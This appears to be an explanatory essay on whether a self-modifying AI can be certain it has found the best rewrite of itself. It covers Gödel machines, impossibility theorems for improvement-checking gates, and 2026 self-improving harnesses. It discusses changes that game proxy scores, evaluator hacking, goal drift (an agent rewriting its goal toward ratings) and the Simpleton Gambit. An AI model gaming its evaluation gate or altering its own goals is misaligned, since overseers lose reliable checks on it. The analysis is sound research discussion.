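# Can a self-modifying AI be certain it has found the best change to itself, and does its stability depend on it?

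## What counts as an ideal self-modification

A self-modifying AI is a program that can change the parts of itself that determine its behaviour: its code, the numerical weights a neural network learns in training, its goals, or its procedure for making decisions. Any such change is a self-modification. A successor is either the modified agent or a new agent that replaces the old one.

The idea of self-improving machines dates from the first years of computing, when Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any person intellectually could also design better machines, so human intelligence would soon fall far behind. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts self-modifying software by what its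 changes achieve. A computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection modifies itself without getting better at anything. A genetic algorithm, which breeds variants of a program's settings and keeps the fittest, does get better, though usually with diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to become better at improving itself as well, and Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

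A program that can rewrite itself has to decide which rewrites to keep. Could it ever be certain that a change is the best one available? If not, would it drift away from its original goals?

### Self-modification in late 2026

Most self-modifying agents in 2026 edit what surrounds the language model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, and leave the model itself unchanged. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) includes in the harness the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tools, the memory and the code that decides when to stop. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that can rewrite any of the source code that runs it at each iteration, while notes on the changes accumulate next to the code. The base model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one run) is frozen, meaning that its weights never change.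 Apart from the model, only the interface that calls it, executes commands and records the run stays fixed.

Some systems use one agent to improve another. In AIDE², an example in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that pass held-out benchmarks, which are tests not used during the improvement process. Frozen weights probably limit how much such loops can improve the agent. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes this limit but warns against inferring that progress below it will be smooth, because the range of programs the agent can reach may itself expand.

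Weights do change when a laboratory trains a new model, and existing models now do part of that work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic placed none of the work at the next level, where no person takes part.

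The company drew up that index from its own Slack messages and other internal records, so the number deserves some caution, but an outside check is consistent with it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, while human researchers remained in control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully retrace the reasoning. Yampolskiy calls an arrangement like this one, in which people and machines share the redesign,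 indirect recursive improvement. In the direct kind, the system makes every modification itself.

### Three claims about a change

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides a self-improvement loop into a solver that carries out tasks, a proposer that generates candidate changes, and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate may be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a mathematical proof checker.

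The gate should track the true objective, meaning whatever the agent or its designers want achieved, whether or not anyone can compute it. Usually it has only a proxy score, a measurable stand-in such as a benchmark result, and a change can easily raise that score without serving the true objective. Gao and colleagues tried a gate that accepted any candidate with a higher score on a fixed set of test tasks. Averaged over three benchmarks and two language models, 45.59% of the candidates it accepted were no better than the versions they replaced. Some had been lucky in a small sample, and others had come to fit the test tasks because the loop kept reusing them.

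*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines these notions formally. The current agent is a program *p*, the candidate is a program *q*, and *J*(*p*) is the score of *p* on the true objective. The candidate is an improvement if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). A gate is a procedure that takes *p* and *q* and always halts, either accepting or rejecting *q*. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

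An agent might want to be certain that a change to itself is an improvement, that it is ideal, or that it preserves the agent's goals. A change is ideal, or optimal, if no other available change scores higher on the true objective. If the agent's goals are preserved through one successor after another, the agent has goal stability. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, though people often treat them as the same.

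A program that optimises other programs for speed can be applied to its own source code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass makes it perhaps 20% faster, the second another 3%, and after a few more the gains reach zero. The first pass improves the program without changing its purpose, but it is not optimal, because the second pass makes the program faster still. The final version need not be optimal either, since it is only the version that this particular optimiser cannot improve further.

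Conversely, a change can be optimal without improving anything. Researchers have solved checkers completely, so a program can play it perfectly. If such a program scrambles its source code, as the virus does, and plays exactly as before, the change is optimal because no available change beats it. A change can also preserve a program's goal without being optimal or an improvement. A chess program that introduces a bug into its own search routine still plays to win, but it plays worse.

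Improvement without goal preservation is the most troubling combination. A customer-service agent whose goal is to solve people's problems might rewrite that goal as earning high ratings. Pursuing ratings might make it more attentive for a while, so that it solves more problems. It has then improved by the true objective, but it has lost its original goal. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described a starker case, the "Simpleton Gambit", in which a large enough reward induces an agent to modify itself to its own detriment. If total reward is the true objective and the offer exceeds anything the agent could otherwise earn, accepting is both an improvement and the optimal change, even though the successor may be too simple to pursue any goal.

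It can be unclear whether a change is an improvement. If one general-purpose agent is better at chess and another at poker, neither is better overall until someone decides how much each game matters. The definition with *J* assumes that this decision has already been made. Yampolskiy, who raises the chess and poker example, concludes that no change is strictly an improvement, only a trade of one ability for another. That is too broad, because a program can be changed to give the same answers in half the time, with no more memory, without losing any ability.

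### What certainty could mean

Suppose an agent must choose among eight programs. It tests each one on the same ten inputs, each with one right answer, and allows one second per input. The eighty runs take at most eighty seconds of computing, and the agent can then be certain which program scored highest because it has checked them all. Moser and colleagues prove more generally that, with a time limit on every computation and a finite list of proposals, simulating each proposal in turn always finishes and finds an improvement on the time-limited score if the list contains one.

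The certainty covers only the ten inputs and the one-second limit. If the designers care about nothing else, the score is the true objective and this certainty is enough. Otherwise, the check can be badly misleading. In an example adapted from Moser and colleagues, one program answers all ten inputs correctly but takes two seconds over each, while another answers five correctly and immediately but gets the other five wrong. The slow program scores zero and the fast one scores five. An agent that replaces the slow program with the fast one is right that the score will rise, but it halves the number of correct answers.

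Now suppose the agent considers every program 1,000 bits long. A thousand bits can store only about 125 characters of plain text, roughly one long sentence, but there are 2<sup>1000</sup> such programs, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. With a time limit on each run, the search is finite, so an answer exists and a simple procedure would eventually find it. But a machine that tested a billion billion programs every second would need more than 10<sup>275</sup> years. Yampolskiy raises the same objection to exhaustive searches through source code, which have a theoretical guarantee but cannot be run in practice.

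Removing the time limit creates a different difficulty, because the agent may not be able to tell whether a candidate is an improvement. Suppose the current program answers nine of the ten inputs correctly, and the candidate has also answered nine correctly but is still working on the tenth. The candidate is an improvement if it eventually produces the right answer, but not if it runs forever. If it is still running after a year, the agent may not know which will happen, and no general method can settle this for every program.

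Reasoning can sometimes show that a computation will end when running it would take too long. If the tenth computation is a loop that counts down from a very large number, a few lines of argument show that it must end. Formal proof from axioms gives this kind of certainty and, unlike a test, can cover infinitely many inputs at once. But the proof is only as good as its axioms, which must describe the hardware, the environment and the objective correctly. Even a flawless proof about a program doesn't protect against a faulty memory chip. A person or program also has to find the proof.

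High probability is the weakest and most practical standard. Gao and colleagues define the true score as the average over a distribution of tasks, and they estimate it from a sample because the distribution contains far more tasks than any agent can try. An agent using this method can limit the expected share of harmful changes among those it accepts, but it cannot be certain that any particular change is harmless.

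Goal preservation is hard to check with these methods. Two programs can give identical answers on ten inputs and pursue different goals on the eleventh, so the eighty runs that identify the best scorer may reveal nothing about its goals. A random sample has the same weakness if the difference shows only in rare situations. A proof could cover those situations, but only if someone can first write a formula for what it means for two agents to have the same goals.

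### The argument from uncertainty to instability

In its simplest form, the argument is that an agent that can rewrite itself will look for the best rewrite but cannot verify that it has found it, because there are too many candidates or because some cannot be evaluated. It must therefore either keep changing itself, since a better version may always exist, or stop at a version it has no particular reason to prefer. Each unverified change may damage its goals, so an agent that never stops will eventually have a successor that pursues something else. Stopping reduces the risk but leaves any earlier damage in place.

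Yampolskiy's worry about accumulating errors gives the argument some support. He compares them to mutations in living things. A bug that doesn't harm performance is hard to detect, so it can pass from one generation to the next and combine with others until the system malfunctions or misjudges the quality of its own successors. A system that misjudges its successors can't reliably decide which modifications to accept.

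An agent's goals can remain stable even if it doesn't know whether it has found the best change to itself. It could be sure that every change it accepts preserves its goals without knowing whether a better change exists. It would then lose some performance but keep its goals. To conclude that its goals are unstable, the argument must separately show that the agent can't verify that a change preserves them.

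A participant in the online discussion *Is it possible for an intelligence to simulate itself?* asked whether something like the halting problem, the impossibility of deciding for every program whether it will finish, applies to goal stability and to friendliness. (A friendly agent has goals whose pursuit is good for people, and a stable agent need not be friendly.) The reply was that people often misread the halting problem as a serious limit on proving programs correct. This reply has some merit, because the impossibility concerns a method that must work for every program, whereas an agent can restrict itself to changes it knows how to check. Whether enough useful changes would remain is much harder to say.

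Researchers have answered the argument in five ways. Jürgen Schmidhuber rejects its premise. He says his Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful, would also prove that the rewrite is the best available. Moser and colleagues hold that no automatic check on changes can be both sound and complete for all programs, even if the agent requires only that a change be an improvement. Researchers who study "tiling" agents, which approve successors that share their goals and their way of deciding, generation after generation, set optimality aside and look for grounds as strong as proof for trusting a successor. Gao and colleagues replace proof with statistical tests that limit how many bad changes are accepted. Advocates of restraint want the agent to change itself only a little, be permanently unable to modify part of its code, or not modify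 itself at all.

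## The view that a machine can prove its rewrite is the best available

An agent may be able to know that a rewrite is its best choice without testing every alternative. It could reason about the rewrites it has not yet found and prove that searching for them would not be worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, used this idea to design a self-modifying program that proves theorems about its own code. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

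### The parts of a Gödel machine

The hardware can be any ordinary computer. It runs once, for *T* time steps, and nobody has to know *T* in advance. At each step, the machine's state *s* is everything in its storage, and *Env* is the state of its surroundings.

The software, *p*, starts with two parts that run side by side. One is a problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm for a robot, that deals with the outside world and may be quite poor at it. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites of *p* that it can prove useful. A rewrite can change any part of *p*, including the proof searcher, but it cannot change a few things that belong to the hardware, such as the clock.

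The designers supply a utility function that defines what "useful" means. Schmidhuber's usual choice is the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = *E*<sub>μ</sub>[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *t* is the current step and *r*(*t*) is the reward at that step. *E*<sub>μ</sub> is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities μ, given the present state of the machine and its surroundings. The designers may know only a set of distributions that contains μ. They can choose a different utility function, such as one based on the worst case, as long as they can write it as a formula.

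One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour, must find hidden depots to refill its tank, and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives. An hour of proof search therefore uses at least a litre of petrol. The utility function takes such resource use into account.

To prove anything about its future, the machine needs premises. The designers write these into *p* as axioms:

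- Hardware axioms describe how each step of computation changes the machine's state.
- Reward axioms give the value of inputs and the cost of actions. One might specify that total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms describe how the surroundings respond to the machine. They may make the surroundings fully predictable or allow a wide range of probability distributions.
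- Initial-state axioms describe what is in storage at the start, including the code of *p* itself.
- Utility axioms define *u*.

The remaining axioms in Schmidhuber's system, *A*, are the standard ones of arithmetic and probability theory. The program *p* can contain a full description of itself, including the description, through the same technique that programmers use to write a program that prints its own source code.

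The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. It could instead list all proofs in order of length, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A technique can add to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording something it has just read from storage, so it can't write an invalid proof. Short techniques get more running time than long ones. If some technique could find a proof in a given number of steps, the searcher will find one in at most a constant multiple of that number. But the constant can be enormous. In a language with 16 instructions, each technique ten instructions long gets about a trillionth of the searcher's time.

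A technique can also propose a rewrite by storing a program in a variable called *switchprog*. If the machine runs this program, it changes *p*. Before that can happen, the technique must prove a statement called the target theorem:

*u*[*s*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) with *switchbit* = 1, *Env*(*t*<sub>1</sub>)] > *u*[*s*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) with *switchbit* = 0, *Env*(*t*<sub>1</sub>)]

*Switchbit* is a bit in storage. If it is 1 at time *t*<sub>1</sub>, the machine runs *switchprog*, and if it is 0, *p* keeps running. The inequality therefore means that the machine can expect more reward if it makes the rewrite at *t*<sub>1</sub> than if it doesn't.

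The time *t*<sub>1</sub> has to be slightly in the future, because checking takes time. Only one small routine in the original software can start a rewrite. It tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem and whether enough time remains before *t*<sub>1</sub>. If both are true, it sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until *t*<sub>1</sub> has passed and hands control to *switchprog*.

### Why the rewrite is not greedy

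A greedy agent accepts any change that beats its present program. It can easily get stuck, because a small gain now may rule out a larger one later. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem (Theorem 4.1 in the fifth version of his paper, December 2006) is meant to show that the target theorem is not greedy, although it looks that way because only one candidate appears in it.

The theorem assumes that the utility function *u* can be expressed as a formula and that the axiom system *A* is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it. If both conditions hold, any change the machine makes to *p* by running a *switchprog* for which it has proved the target theorem is "globally optimal". Here, "globally optimal" means that starting the present *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

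The proof is short. If *switchbit* stays at 0, *p* keeps running, including its proof searcher. The searcher will produce more candidates, and the machine will run any that pass the same test. The value of leaving the code as it is therefore includes the value of every better rewrite that further search might find, weighted by its probability. If a candidate has a higher value than this, switching to it is better than continuing to search.

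Suppose a robot would earn 4 over the rest of its life if it never changed its program. It finds a rewrite that would earn 10, counting any further rewrites that would follow. A greedy agent would accept at once, because 10 is more than 4. But sensor data due tomorrow will give the proof searcher an even chance of finding a rewrite worth 16. If it doesn't find one, the robot can still use the first rewrite, which will be worth only 8 by then because of the delay. Waiting is therefore worth half of 16 plus half of 8, or 12. Since 10 is less than 12, the target theorem, which states that switching now is better than waiting, is false. A robot with true axioms can't prove it, so it keeps searching.

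Now suppose the data will not arrive until next month. The better rewrite would then earn only 12 in the time left, and the fallback only 6, so waiting is worth 9 on average. Rewriting now is worth 10, so the target theorem is true, and the robot makes the rewrite if it finds a proof. There was still an even chance that waiting would have led to a rewrite worth 12. The theorem shows that rewriting now has a higher expected value than waiting, but not that the new program is the best one available.

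Because utility covers the machine's whole life, the machine can also accept a loss now for a gain later. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year lifetime that spends the first ten years building itself a faster computer, after proving that this will increase its total expected reward.

The machine only has to prove which side of the inequality is larger, not calculate both sides, and this can be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time to make. The faster searcher can find what the slower one would have found, but sooner, so there is little reason to delay the change. In another example, the most rewarding behaviour is to press a lever repeatedly, but the initial problem solver starts with a long preparation that earns nothing. A short proof could show that the machine should skip the preparation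 and start pressing.

Most cases would be harder, because the machine would have to establish an upper limit on what its own future search could achieve. Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at Toronto, wrote in his notes on the design that assuming such a searcher "almost feels like cheating", since building one must be as hard as building a general AI. He describes the searcher as able to compute expected utility, which is more than Schmidhuber requires. But he is right that the difficulty lies in the searcher's task, since the optimality theorem is easy to prove because the target theorem is so demanding.

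Schmidhuber also offers a less demanding version, the relaxed target theorem, which replaces ">" with "≥". The machine then changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse, and the corresponding optimality theorem guarantees that switching is at least as good as waiting. He gives the example of an agent whose fridge is empty at 8.00 pm and whose local shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can still prove that it should rewrite its plan for the evening, leave now and settle the details on the way.

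The relaxed version can accept a change that improves nothing, so it isn't a sound gate in the strict sense. A machine that used it might swap between equivalent versions of itself forever, if swapping used no resources. Its expected reward would never fall, so an agent can keep changing without getting worse.

### What prevents a later rewrite from doing harm

The first rewrite may replace the proof searcher, and with it the rule that every change needs a proof. People often asked Schmidhuber what would then stop later changes from being destructive. He replied that the first proof already accounts for them, because utility includes all reward until the end of the machine's life. Any harm from a later change therefore counts against the earlier change that made it possible.

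Suppose the robot, which can expect 9 from waiting, considers a rewrite that would loosen its test for future changes. The new version would have an even chance of earning 15 or of accepting a bad change and earning only 1. The rewrite is therefore worth 8 on average, less than the 9 from waiting, so the robot can't prove that it should make the rewrite.

Schmidhuber applies the same reasoning to a machine that might improve how it learns, then how it improves its learning, and so on without end. In Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for a general audience, he explains that these levels collapse into one and need no separate proofs, because a proof that a change is useful must cover its effect on every later change. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reach the same conclusion from a different starting point. They construct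 a program that can simulate and modify its own code, give it Schmidhuber's proof requirement, and show that it makes the same sequence of rewrites as a Gödel machine.

The machine could also try to rewrite its utility function, for example to one that promises huge rewards for doing nothing. Schmidhuber argues that the machine evaluates any new function by its present one, and that the behaviour this new function led to would score badly under the present one. The machine can change its goals only if it can prove that the change serves its current goals.

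This protection is strong, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will keep its goals or its intelligence. If reward comes only from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, Schmidhuber accepts that the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Doing so would score higher on the original utility function, much as accepting the Simpleton Gambit scores higher on total reward. The successor would still behave as the original goals require, provided the axioms were right about its environment, but it could no longer reconsider if the environment changed.

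The reply about later rewrites is logically correct, but it makes the first proof much harder. That proof has to cover the successor's whole future, including changes it will make because of proofs the present machine hasn't found.

### What "globally optimal" leaves out

Schmidhuber writes that the rewrite chosen under Theorem 4.1 is the best of all relevant changes, relative to the machine's resources and its initial strategy for searching for proofs. The result is also relative to the axioms and the utility function, so it is weaker than a guarantee that the change is optimal by the true objective.

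A rewrite can be globally optimal for one robot and not for another with the same goal, depending on how well each searches for proofs. Suppose both robots consider the rewrite worth 10. The first has a good proof searcher, so waiting is worth 12 to it, and it turns the rewrite down. The second has a slow searcher, so waiting is worth only 9, and it may accept. A worse searcher lowers the value of waiting, so a mediocre rewrite is more likely to qualify.

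The theorem also applies only to changes the machine makes. It remains true even if the machine never proves a target theorem and so runs its original program for its entire lifetime, however poor that program is.

Consistent axioms can still be false, so Zhang and colleagues claim too much when they write that consistency turns a proof into a true comparison of utilities. For example, an axiom could put the capacity of the robot's tank at ten litres when it is really five, without causing a contradiction. The robot could then correctly prove from its axioms that it should set off on an eight-hour journey, and run out of fuel on the way.

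Schmidhuber acknowledges part of this problem. All physical hardware makes errors, so he suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability. He sees no difficulty in this, since the machine can reason about probabilities using the usual axioms. But it means the machine can show at most that a rewrite is very likely its best bet, if its assumptions are right.

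The utility function may be wrong too. If a Gödel machine works as a customer-service agent and its utility function rewards high ratings, it will search for rewrites that provably raise its ratings. Its proofs will apply only to the ratings, which are a proxy for good service.

An optimal rewrite does not give the machine unlimited abilities. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof that a change is better by some utility function from a proof that an agent can solve a problem beyond its available resources. Schmidhuber agrees that a Gödel machine can only compute what an ordinary computer can.

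### Improvements without proofs

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that, even with unlimited computing power, his Gödel machine must therefore ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. In some environments, with some utility functions, it could never prove any target theorem. He compares these cases with Blum's speed-up theorem, by which some problems have no fastest program. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs were too long for its time and memory. Moser and colleagues show that a proof requirement of this kind misses infinitely many improvements.

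Critics have also cited Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding any nontrivial question about what programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem applies to functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life will encounter only finitely many events. This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing useful can be proved, but it is less helpful in practice because a finite question can still take far longer than the machine's lifetime to settle, as with the search through all programs 1,000 bits long.

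He also replies more generally that these limits shouldn't worry anyone, because people couldn't do much either where no proof exists. This is reasonable if he means that people can't prove the unprovable either. But people often improve things without proof. An engineer who changes how a neural network learns, and finds that the network does better on a large set of new examples, has good evidence of an improvement but usually no proof. A Gödel machine would have to reject the same change unless it could prove from its axioms that making the change was better than waiting.

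The machine can use evidence of this kind, since it can record its observations as facts and reason about probabilities. Schmidhuber points out that researchers already prove theorems about learning in uncertain environments. But those theorems rest on assumptions about how the data arise, and it is hard to know which assumptions are true for a large neural network in an open environment. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace proof with statistical evidence in *Statistical Gödel Machines* because, they say, such proofs are hard to obtain from noisy evaluations. Better automated theorem provers would make proofs easier to find, but they wouldn't establish which assumptions are true.

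### Attempts to build one

Nobody appears to have built a full Gödel machine as of October 2026. In his paper, Schmidhuber left open the practical question of which useful theorems designers should supply as extra axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove everything from scratch.

He worked on an implementation with Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) presented early work, but the machine was still under construction two years later. Steunebrink described its progress in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI.

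By then Steunebrink had built a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and change its own code and internal state. Sleight divides computation into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two, so a program on a desktop computer has about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. A program can cripple itself by changing its code, but it can't crash the system that runs it. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

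Producing the proofs was still an unsolved problem. The machine needed a formal description of how its own code runs, in a form that the code could use. Its theorem prover would then have to reason about a running program that had limited resources and contained the prover, whereas automated reasoning usually relies on its subject not changing. Steunebrink also named Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, as a possible obstacle. He was also working on systems that would grow under human supervision, with regular tests and corrections.

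More recent systems named after the Gödel machine do not prove that their rewrites are improvements. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes its coding agent as an attempt to realise Schmidhuber's idea, but the agent tests its rewrites on benchmarks. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* reports on another self-rewriting agent, from a Saudi university, and calls it a step toward a true Gödel machine. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that developers of the self-improving systems they review have given up Schmidhuber's guarantee and rely on statistical estimates of whether a change helps.

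## The view that no general test can certify an improvement

Few changes to an agent come with a proof that they are worthwhile, so developers usually test them. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can correctly decide for every proposed change whether it is an improvement, even when the objective is as simple as printing the digit 1. Their proof builds on two older theorems about what one program can determine about another.

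### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936, Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose a program *H* could. A programmer could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code and does the opposite of what *H* predicts, looping forever if *H* predicts that *D* will finish and stopping if *H* predicts that *D* will run forever. *H* would therefore be wrong about *D*.

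Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. His theorem concerns a program's behaviour, meaning which inputs it answers and what its answers are. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an if-then-else statement, which is easy to check.

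If a checker could always tell whether a program prints 1 when its input is 0, it could also solve the halting problem. Given any program *m*, a programmer could write a new program that runs *m*, discards the result and then prints 1. The new program prints 1 exactly when *m* finishes, so the checker could tell whether *m* ever does. With small changes, the same construction works for every other property the theorem covers.

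Neither theorem prevents anyone from proving things about a particular program.

### A candidate that does the opposite

Moser and colleagues use this same property, printing 1 when the input is 0, as their true objective:

*J*(*p*) = 1 if *p* halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and *J*(*p*) = 0 otherwise.

*V*(*p*, *q*) is 1 if the gate accepts replacing the current program *p* with the candidate *q*, and 0 if it rejects the replacement. Their Theorem 1 is that no gate is both sound and complete for this objective.

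Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that *J*(*p*) = 0. The proof constructs a candidate *q* that runs the gate on *p* and on *q* itself, and then behaves as follows:

*q*(0) = 0 if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1

*q*(0) = 1 if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 0

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and scores no better than *p*, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

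The definition of *q* can refer to *q* without being circular because of a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable procedure that turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Here the procedure turns any program *e* into one that runs *V*(*p*, *e*), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts *e* and 1 if it rejects *e*. The theorem therefore guarantees a program *q* that behaves like the procedure's output on *q*.

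The argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, such as success rate on a set of tasks or expected reward in a random environment, as long as one program scores higher than another. Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general for the self-simulating programs they construct. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and present the explicit candidate as their addition. They have also written Theorems 1 to 3 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so the main doubts are about how much the theorems matter in practice.

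They call the candidate a formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system exploits the test meant to judge it. The comparison is loose, because evaluator hacking gets bad work accepted, whereas a sound gate always rejects this candidate, which then performs well. The agent loses little by the rejection, since the gate can instead accept a one-line program that prints 1, which scores just as high.

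An agent only needs to find one improvement, not recognise every one. Moser and colleagues therefore also consider a searcher, *S*, which receives a possibly endless list of proposed programs and the code that generates the list. The searcher must return an improvement from the list if there is one, and otherwise report that it found nothing. They prove in Theorem 2 that no searcher can always finish and meet this requirement for every list.

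The list on which *S* fails begins with a candidate *q* and then forever repeats the current program *p*, which outputs 0. On input 0, *q* runs *S* on this list and outputs 0 if *S* returns *q*, and 1 otherwise.

- If *S* returns *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is not an improvement.
- If *S* returns *p*, that is not an improvement either.
- If *S* returns nothing, then *q* outputs 1, so *S* has missed an improvement.

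The proof depends on the rule that the searcher can return only programs from the list. Without that rule, it could respond to this list by returning its own one-line program that prints 1. Theorem 2 therefore matters most for an agent whose proposals come from a source that can predict its choices.

### Random and hidden gates

No gate that always halts can be right with probability at least two thirds on every pair of programs, even if it tosses coins that the candidate can't predict (Proposition 1). Suppose such a gate existed and tossed three coins. An ordinary program could run it on all eight sequences of heads and tails, and accept the candidate if at least half of them lead to acceptance. That program would be right about every pair, which contradicts Theorem 1. The same argument works for more tosses, because a gate that halts on every sequence can use only finitely many tosses for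 any one pair.

A gate can still be right about most of the candidates an agent is likely to meet. Statistical tests are meant to provide this kind of guarantee, and Proposition 1 doesn't rule it out.

Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists, so the gate isn't sound and complete for all programs. Secrecy also tends to become less effective over time, since a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones or from reviewers' comments. Adding reviewers doesn't make the gate sound and complete either, because a single program can simulate any fixed group of programs and the rules by which they interact.

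Moser and colleagues say that these are worst-case results and don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates. Yampolskiy likewise accepts that Rice's theorem is no obstacle for programs people design with a specific goal in mind. The difficulty he sees with such programs is that nobody knows how a system could test for intelligence greater than its own.

### Improvements that a sound gate misses

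A gate can be sound if it doesn't have to be complete. One way is to accept a candidate only when it comes with a proof, in a fixed and reliable formal system, that *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). Moser and colleagues' main example of such a gate is the Gödel machine. Any gate of this kind must miss infinitely many improvements.

Suppose a proof-based test missed only finitely many improvements. A program could then list every improvement by working through all possible proofs and adding the few exceptions from a table. To find out whether some program *p* prints 1 on input 0, an agent could run *p* and watch the list at the same time. If *p* prints 1, the agent will see it in the run. If it doesn't, replacing *p* with the one-line program that prints 1 is an improvement, and that replacement will eventually appear on the list. The agent could therefore settle the question for every program, which Rice's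 theorem rules out.

For this simple objective, the current program is the hard one to judge. An agent that knows its current program fails can confirm any improvement by running the candidate until it prints 1. But if the current program never finishes and the formal system can't prove this, the gate rejects every improvement. With a richer objective, such as answering every possible input correctly, the candidate can be just as hard to judge.

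Schmidhuber's relaxed requirement, a proof that a change will not make things worse, would help here. The one-line program scores 1, and no program scores higher, so an agent can prove that switching to it won't lower its score, even if it can't tell whether its present program works. The agent would then reach the best possible score without knowing whether it had improved.

### Time limits and human judgement

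The difficulty disappears if the objective has a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, because the searcher can then run every proposal. In Theorem 3, the formal version of this claim, a candidate scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps, and the searcher also limits the time for generating each proposal. The limits can grow with the size of the program, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

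The candidate from Theorem 2 fails under these conditions because it has to run the searcher inside itself. If it finished within *T* steps, the searcher would have to simulate that whole run, which would take at least as many steps. The candidate would have to wait for the simulation to end before choosing its output, so its run would be longer than itself, which is impossible. It therefore can't finish in time and scores 0, and the searcher correctly passes over it. A candidate could save time by guessing the searcher's choice, but the searcher would run it and score whatever it did.

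Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to agents that act in an environment, under stricter assumptions. The agent must have finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of steps and a limit on computation at each step. The environment's probabilities and rewards must be rational numbers that a program can compute. The searcher can then compute the exact expected reward by going through every possible history. This can take a very long time, because ten possible observations at each of 20 steps allow up to 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of observations.

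If the probabilities or rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, a program may be unable to determine whether two expected rewards are exactly equal. It can still calculate both to any accuracy it needs, and accept a candidate only if the candidate's expected reward is higher by a clear margin.

The time-limited score can still mislead, as it did when a fast program replaced a slower but more accurate one. Moser and colleagues suggest raising the limit from time to time, so that good behaviour that takes longer can count toward the score.

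The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a program. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on judgement from outside the automated loop. This limit on the theorems doesn't show that people would judge well. Nobody has a general method for solving the halting problem by hand, and a reviewer who approves whatever an automated report recommends adds nothing. But a person can supply information the program lacks, such as whether the designers want the new behaviour.

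### Whether a best program exists

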